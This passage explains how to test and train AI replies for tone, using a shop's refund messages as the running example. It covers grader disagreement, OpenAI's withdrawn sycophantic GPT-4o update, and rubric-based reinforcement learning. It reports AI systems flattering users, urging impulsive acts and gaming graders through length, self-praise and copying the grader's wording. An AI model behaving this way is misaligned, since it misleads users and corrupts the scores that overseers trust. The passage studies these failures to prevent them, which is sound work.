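| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | Accept | Reject |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | Accept | Reject |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Reject | Reject |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 10 | Accept | Reject |

The better grader depends on how the shop treats the disagreement:

| Treatment of disagreement | Grader A | Grader B |
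|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority | 80% | 60% |
| Average share of people who agree with the grader | 56% | 68% |
| Gives a verdict that at least half find reasonable | 80% | 100% |

Grader A wins under majority voting because it agrees with the six-to-four majority on replies 2 and 3. Its one mistake is accepting a reply that everyone rejects, and majority voting gives that mistake the same weight as disagreeing with a narrow majority. The other two methods give it more weight, so Grader B wins.

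The third method's scores depend on how many people must find a verdict reasonable. If the shop requires seven out of ten instead of five, only "accept" is allowed for reply 3 and only "reject" for reply 4, so both graders score 80%. The method is also too generous if people find both verdicts reasonable for nearly every reply, because almost any grader will then get a high score.

Majority voting suits questions of fact, such as whether a reply names the right refund, because the minority has probably made a mistake. For tone, the shop should report the share of people who accept the reply, since that estimates how many customers it will please. The shop should also check who rejects the reply. An 80% share may be fine if the other 20% have nothing in common, but not if they are mostly people who have recently lost someone. The allowed set is most useful for testing graders, because it lets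 a grader take either side when both are defensible.

A tester can't work out the allowed set from forced choices. A split of six to four may mean that all ten people find both verdicts reasonable, or that two camps each find the other's verdict wrong. Guerdan and colleagues proved this for any question that gives raters no way to say "both". They also showed how much it can matter, using online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Raters had to choose one label, so nobody knows how many of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried several assumptions and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. They then measured how often each grader made the same decision as people:

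| Assumed share of those raters who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The comments and the graders' task are the same in every row, but the standard for toxicity changes. At 0%, a comment counts as toxic only if half of the raters chose a toxic label. At 30%, it takes only 29% of them, because 0.29 + 0.30 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Mistral Small seems to call nearly everything toxic, which would explain its climb from 6% to 100%, since that answer is right more often as the standard loosens. A team that relied on majority agreement would choose Sonnet in every row. In the 30% row, that choice loses 29 of 84 points, the 34% loss that Guerdan and colleagues warned about.

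That figure comes from one dataset and an assumption about what raters would have said. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and puts the loss at up to 31%.

Guerdan and colleagues' simulations also suggest how to spend a limited budget. With one rating per item, the decision to allow or suppress an output differed from the whole population's decision on 30% of items. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of grader more than any other change they tried. Letting raters answer "maybe" made one rating about as useful as three without that option.

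### Tone in OpenAI's Model Spec

AI developers face the same problem with far more varied readers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, addresses it by ranking instructions. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come instructions from OpenAI's system messages, then those from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly allows swearing, which a guideline would otherwise rule out. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this level to avoid being paternalistic.

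In a summary of an earlier version, OpenAI described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and said it could be adapted. This description sets no limits on those qualities, so a tester still has to decide how much warmth is enough.

Some limits on warmth are firmer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a root rule added in October 2025 discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model, even if they see it as a companion. Users can turn up the warmth in ChatGPT's settings, but they can't switch off that rule. The Model Spec also discourages sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them to please them. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, where sycophancy is common.

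OpenAI has repeatedly changed the default tone of its models. On January 22, 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and 19 days later it made the model's tone more "measured and grounded". In March it reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI says problems of tone and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks, and it describes these changes without giving measurements.

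The Model Spec describes a target that OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully meet, so a shop can't cite it as evidence that the shop's replies will have the right tone. The shop should write its own instructions, which take precedence over the spec's guidelines, and repeat its tone test whenever the underlying model changes.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

A model can pass its tests and still have an unacceptable tone, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On April 24 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

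Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of questions | Results generally looked good, including those on behavior |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version | Those users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off |
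| Test for sycophancy | None was part of the release process |

Some of the experts worried about the change in tone and style, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It also said that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each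 week.

OpenAI suspects that the model became sycophantic because of the combined effect of several changes, each of which had looked good on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test also used those ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to earn them by flattery.

OpenAI then promised to let behavioral problems, including those of personality, block a launch even when the A/B results are good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some releases early.

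The blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts, but that is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI's accounts don't show how often experts had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and a company that stopped for every uneasy tester might never release anything. A practical compromise is to treat unease as a reason for another test. If two experts independently say that a model feels wrong, the team can ask them for examples, name the fault and measure how often it occurs before deciding whether to release it.

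### Can user approval be the pass mark?

There is a good argument for letting users judge tone, because customers can hardly be wrong about whether they found a reply hurtful, even if they can be wrong about facts such as when a refund is due. Experts may also have tastes that customers don't share.

The GPT-4o update is a strong counterexample to the claim that approval is enough, because users in the A/B test liked the new version and OpenAI still had good reasons to withdraw it. Part of the problem is that an A/B test, like Jepsen and Jensen's preference test, doesn't show whether either version is acceptable. It also averages over all users, so a model could please 95 users in 100 slightly, encourage the other five to do something reckless, and still beat the old version.

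Ratings given straight after a reply also miss harm that the customer hasn't discovered yet. Suppose the shop's model tells customers that their refund will arrive in two days, when it takes five. Customers will probably rate this reply higher than the true one if the shop asks at once, but lower if it asks a week later.

Yet user feedback also helped lead OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. Users in a small test had approved of the update before it launched, but reactions from millions of people then helped reveal the mistake. Users' reactions are therefore useful for detecting problems, though their approval shouldn't be enough for a pass.

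Few users leave ratings, so the alarm is slow. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead estimated users' satisfaction with whole chatbot conversations. The method reads a language model's internal activity as it processes a conversation and converts this to a score from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted the conversion to 700 real conversations that experts had scored. Agreement with the experts was 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.73 for a large language model that wrote its scores. A smaller version of the method also reached 0.73 and cost about $4 per 100,000 conversations instead of $124.

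At that price, a company can score every conversation and notice a sudden change. But the score estimates what experts think, because no users rated the conversations. The experts agreed closely, at more than 0.90, partly because they all used one rubric, which a language model had drafted from extreme examples. Users may not share the experts' standard. When Sun and colleagues retrained the method on another dataset, agreement was 0.70 on wordiness but only 0.50 on correctness. They also expect the method to work less well on single replies, where the user hasn't yet reacted. The shop sends mostly single replies, so it would learn less from such a score than a chatbot company would.

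### A tone requirement for the shop

The shop should first describe what too little and too much look like for each part of tone that matters to it:

| Part of tone | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | Ignores a harm or loss the customer mentioned | Claims grief the shop can't feel, or spends longer on the loss than on the answer |
| Cheerfulness | Reads like an automatic notice | Celebrates or jokes when the customer has reported a harm or loss |
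| Agreement | Argues over something that makes no difference | Praises the customer for nothing, or accepts a false claim to keep the peace |

Then it needs examples for each context, because the same words can move from one column to another:

| Context | Too little | Acceptable | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing question | "See our billing policy." | "You're right, and we've refunded the extra $38." | "We're devastated to have let you down." |
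| Broken present | "Refund issued." | "I'm sorry it arrived cracked, especially with the party on Friday." | "We can only imagine your heartbreak." |
| Bereavement | "Duplicate charge refunded." | "I'm sorry to hear that your mother has died. We've refunded the extra $38, and you don't need to do anything." | "Your mother will live on in all our hearts." |

Customers should judge the replies, since employees may have grown used to the shop's style. For the bereavement replies, the panel should include people who have dealt with companies after a death. Each person reads the customer's message and the reply, rates each part of the tone as too little, about right or too much, and then says whether the reply would be acceptable. They can also answer "either verdict is reasonable", which the shop reports separately instead of counting as acceptance.

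If the shop requires 80% of a ten-person panel to accept a reply, a reply that only 60% of customers would accept has a 17% chance of passing. With a panel of 30 and the same requirement, that chance falls to 2%, and a reply that 90% of customers would accept has a 97% chance of passing.

Getting 30 opinions on each of 240 replies would take 7,200 judgments, or 60 hours at half a minute each. The shop can save much of that time by asking ten people first. A reply passes if all ten accept it and fails if five or fewer do. Only replies accepted by six to nine people go to another 20.

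If one message in 200 mentions a death, a random sample of 240 replies will include only about one reply to such a message. The shop should therefore collect these messages from its records, remove the names, and test the AI's replies to them as a separate group with its own required pass rate.

The panel can't approve live replies, so the shop has to test a model grader against the panel's answers and then have it apply the descriptions day to day. Any message that mentions a death should still go to an employee. Only one message in 200 does, so this adds little work, and it protects the customers whom a wrong tone would hurt most.

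The last part of the requirement is that the substance of a reply doesn't change with the customer's tone. To test this, the shop rewrites one complaint in several ways, making the customer calm, furious, grieving, or certain that the policy promises a refund in two days. The refund, the deadline and the rule about returns should be the same in every reply. A program can compare the amounts and dates, but a person should look for promises, because a customer may take a sympathetic line like "We'll do everything we can to get you a kettle by Friday" as a commitment.

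Some differences are legitimate, so the requirement should list what may change as well as what may not. For example, the shop may want to offer the grieving customer a return on the kettle she bought for her mother. All the versions of one complaint count as a single case. If the shop tests 300 different complaints and finds no forbidden change, the rule of three puts the true rate of forbidden changes below 1%.

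A reply has to pass the panel's standard for tone and the check on substance separately.

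## Training a model against a graded criterion

The shop can also use its rubric to train the model, so that more drafts pass in the first place. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a grader or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is the reward. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended it to open-ended medical and scientific questions with the following loop:

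1. A language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A model grader decides which criteria each answer meets. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.
4. A program compares each answer with the other 15. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the answer's "advantage".
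5. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then moves on to new questions.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits two other 2025 papers with the same idea: *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* and *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*.

Gunjal and colleagues' best rubric reward gave each answer one overall score based on the whole rubric, instead of adding up scores for each criterion. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it beat a plain rating from 1 to 10 by up to 31%. But GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the test, so the result can't show whether the model had learned to answer better or only to get higher scores from GPT-4o-mini.

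### Three rewards for the same replies

Suppose the shop's model writes four replies to each complaint, and the pass mark is 80 out of 100. The shop could reward only passing replies, reward every reply in proportion to its score, or give half the reward for passing and half for the score. The table shows the advantages at three stages of training:

| Scores of the four replies | Pass only | In proportion | Half and half |
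|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 50, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.26, −0.63, +0.63, +1.26 | −1.26, −0.63, +0.63, +1.26 |
| 40, 50, 70, 80 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −1.26, −0.63, +0.63, +1.26 | −0.80, −0.63, −0.27, +1.70 |
| 80, 85, 95, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.26, −0.63, +0.63, +1.26 | −1.26, −0.63, +0.63, +1.26 |

With the pass-only reward, the model learns nothing when all four replies fail, even though a reply that scores 60 is much better than one that scores 20. If each reply has a 5% chance of passing, 66% of groups of eight contain no pass. The model also learns nothing when all the replies pass, so the reward doesn't train it to improve from 80 to 100.

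The proportional reward always gives a signal, but in the middle row it encourages the reply that scores 70, which the shop would reject. If that reply gets everything right except the refund, the rest of it is of little use to the customer.

The mixed reward slightly discourages the output that scored 70. In the other two rows, it gives the same advantages as the proportional reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of one half. The mixed reward therefore still gives useless partial credit while the model is too weak to pass.

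He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained the model Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions with each of these rewards. A response passed their test only if it met every criterion.

| Reward | Single requests | Long conversations | Standing instructions | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| Pass only | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
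| In proportion | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Half and half | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 55.7% |

The pass-only reward had the best average, but the test scored outputs by the same criterion as that reward. The proportional reward did best in long conversations. The last row also contains a mistake, since its three results average 52.8%, which would put the mixed reward last instead of second.

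*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) reports the opposite result. An outcome reward of 1 or 0 left most groups without a useful signal, and a rubric reward did best on a test of general knowledge. The difference may come from how often each model passed before training. Maverick fully passed about half of He and colleagues' test before training, so its groups probably mixed passes and failures much more often. For a model that hardly ever passes, a graded reward is more practical, at least at first.

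### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Training against any of these rewards can produce outputs that score well without being good, a problem researchers call reward hacking or over-optimization. Something similar happened with speech enhancers trained for high PESQ scores.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with the usual weighted sum as the reward. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria kept out of training. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer.

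A language model applied both sets of criteria, and no clinicians judged the answers. But two model graders that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more rubric item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

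A grader's mistakes and a rubric's omissions can both cause such a decline. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated the two causes by comparing the training grader with a panel of three stronger models. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited early on, and 65% by the end. In about a third of all the wrong credits studied, the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. With a more accurate training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% of the new credits throughout training.

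Even with the better grader, the rubrics were a problem. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% for avoiding something.

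Length is the most common exploit in these experiments, but there are others. The model in He and colleagues' study added sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that another system reached a 100% pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases by exploiting its grader, compared with 68% without the exploit. Its outputs mimicked the grader's phrasing.

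In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted weaknesses in the grading by giving a bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time, and recorded when the model began to exploit it. In the medical training, that took 68 steps for phrases of blessing and 460 for self-praise, so a short training run can look safe only because the model hasn't yet found the weakness. The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for one trained without a bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. In two of the eight settings, the model never exploited the bonus.

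Training on rubrics can also improve outputs. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of reward improved creative and other writing on held-out criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), 25 machine learning experts compared research plans from a model before and after training, and preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgments. However, they found its plans less feasible, preferring them on that point only 36% of the time. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words and used a stronger grader to decide when to stop training. The training grader's scores kept rising, but the stronger grader's scores began to diverge from them at about step 120, so the researchers used the model from step 100.

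### How much the remedies recover

Yang and colleagues left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut would raise the score every time. Of these experiments, this comes closest to training with held-out criteria, although every criterion is still used at some point. They measured quality with a second, stronger grader that was not used in training. In the ordinary medical run, the training grader's score rose to 72%, while the second grader's peaked at 31.2% and then declined.

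*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead changed how the reward combines the criteria. It sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. It also added conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

| Remedy | Quality before the decline | Ordinary training | With the remedy | Loss recovered |
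|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of criteria, with canceling conditions | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 | 38% |
| Groups of criteria, original wording | 54.1 | 26.0 | 34.9 | 32% |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.7 | 38% |
| Half the maximum length | 54.1 | 26.0 | 27.1 | 4% |
| Half the criteria left out at each step, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 63% |
| Half the criteria left out at each step, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 | 41% |

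The percentages in the last column are only roughly comparable. In the first four rows, the starting figure is the untrained model's score on the physicians' criteria. In the last two rows, it is the second grader's highest score during ordinary training, and the later figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

Making the grouped reward stricter or more lenient made little difference to quality. When an answer had to satisfy the whole rubric to earn any reward, quality was 36.9, even though about two-thirds of the groups of answers gave no training signal. With four levels of partial credit for each group of criteria, it was 36.3. In this experiment, quality suffered when the reward added up separate criteria, because easy points could then make up for missing advice.

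A penalty for straying from the original model restored quality only by stopping the model from learning. Yang and colleagues also tested giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers, but this scored 27.0, worse than applying no remedy.

Using a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, in training reduced the loss of overall quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment from 2.26 to 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. A better grader can also show when to stop training, even if it is used only for monitoring. In both subjects that Yang and colleagues tested, the ordinary model at its peak was better than the later models trained with half the criteria left out. The peak score slightly overstates the model's quality because it is the best of about 30 measurements, but stopping early is still the simplest remedy here.

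Rubrics can also change during training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had a language model compare new answers with those of an earlier version and write criteria for differences the rubric had missed. One new criterion penalized listing too many things. In a test where a model grader chooses between two answers, the results were:

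| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Rubrics revised during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

After correction for length, the fixed rubrics show no gain and the revised rubrics show only a small one. Rezaei and colleagues didn't track a decline, so we can't tell how much of a decline their method would reverse.

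*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines the rubric with a second score for overall quality, given without the rubric. This raised the result from 77.0 to 84.7 on a benchmark of how well rewards identify good responses. The benchmark involves no training, so it doesn't show whether a model would learn to exploit both scores.

### Keeping the acceptance test separate

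Since none of these remedies is complete, a high score on the training rubric is poor evidence that a model is acceptable. The acceptance test needs outputs, graders and, where possible, criteria that were not used in training. OpenAI instead used thumbs-up ratings both to train and to test the GPT-4o update. *EvoRS* (2026) adds that developers must check the reward itself on outputs produced during training, not only on a fixed set.

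The shop could divide the work like this:

| Purpose | Complaints | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training set | Cheap model grader with the rubric |
| Deciding when to stop | Second set | Stronger model grader, with and without the rubric |
| Acceptance | New set, used once | Customer panel for tone, employees and programs for facts |

The stronger grader shouldn't also decide on acceptance. If the shop uses that grader's scores to pick the best of 30 versions, it will tend to pick one that the grader overrates. Reusing the acceptance set causes a similar problem, so if the model fails and the shop retrains it to fix those failures, the next test needs new complaints.

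*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that fixed checks run by a program should decide whether an output is accepted, with a model grader's verdict as only one input. This approach suits refund amounts and dates, but not tone.

A reasonable objection to separating the training rubric from the acceptance test is that a model should be trained on exactly what its users want. If the shop cares about false promises, leaving them out of the training rubric just to keep the acceptance test independent would be foolish. Rezaei and colleagues offer some mathematical support. They prove a limit on how far a rubric can push training in the wrong direction, and the limit shrinks as the rubric covers more of what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, which put so little weight on what to avoid, show the harm in leaving things out.

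The objection is right about which qualities to train for, so the shop should include every quality it wants in the training rubric. But it should keep the complaints and judges it will use for acceptance out of training. When a program can check exactly what the shop wants, such as the refund amount, the shop can use the same check for both training and acceptance, as long as the acceptance complaints are new. A model grader's score for warmth only estimates how customers will react, and it becomes less reliable as a test the more the shop trains on it.
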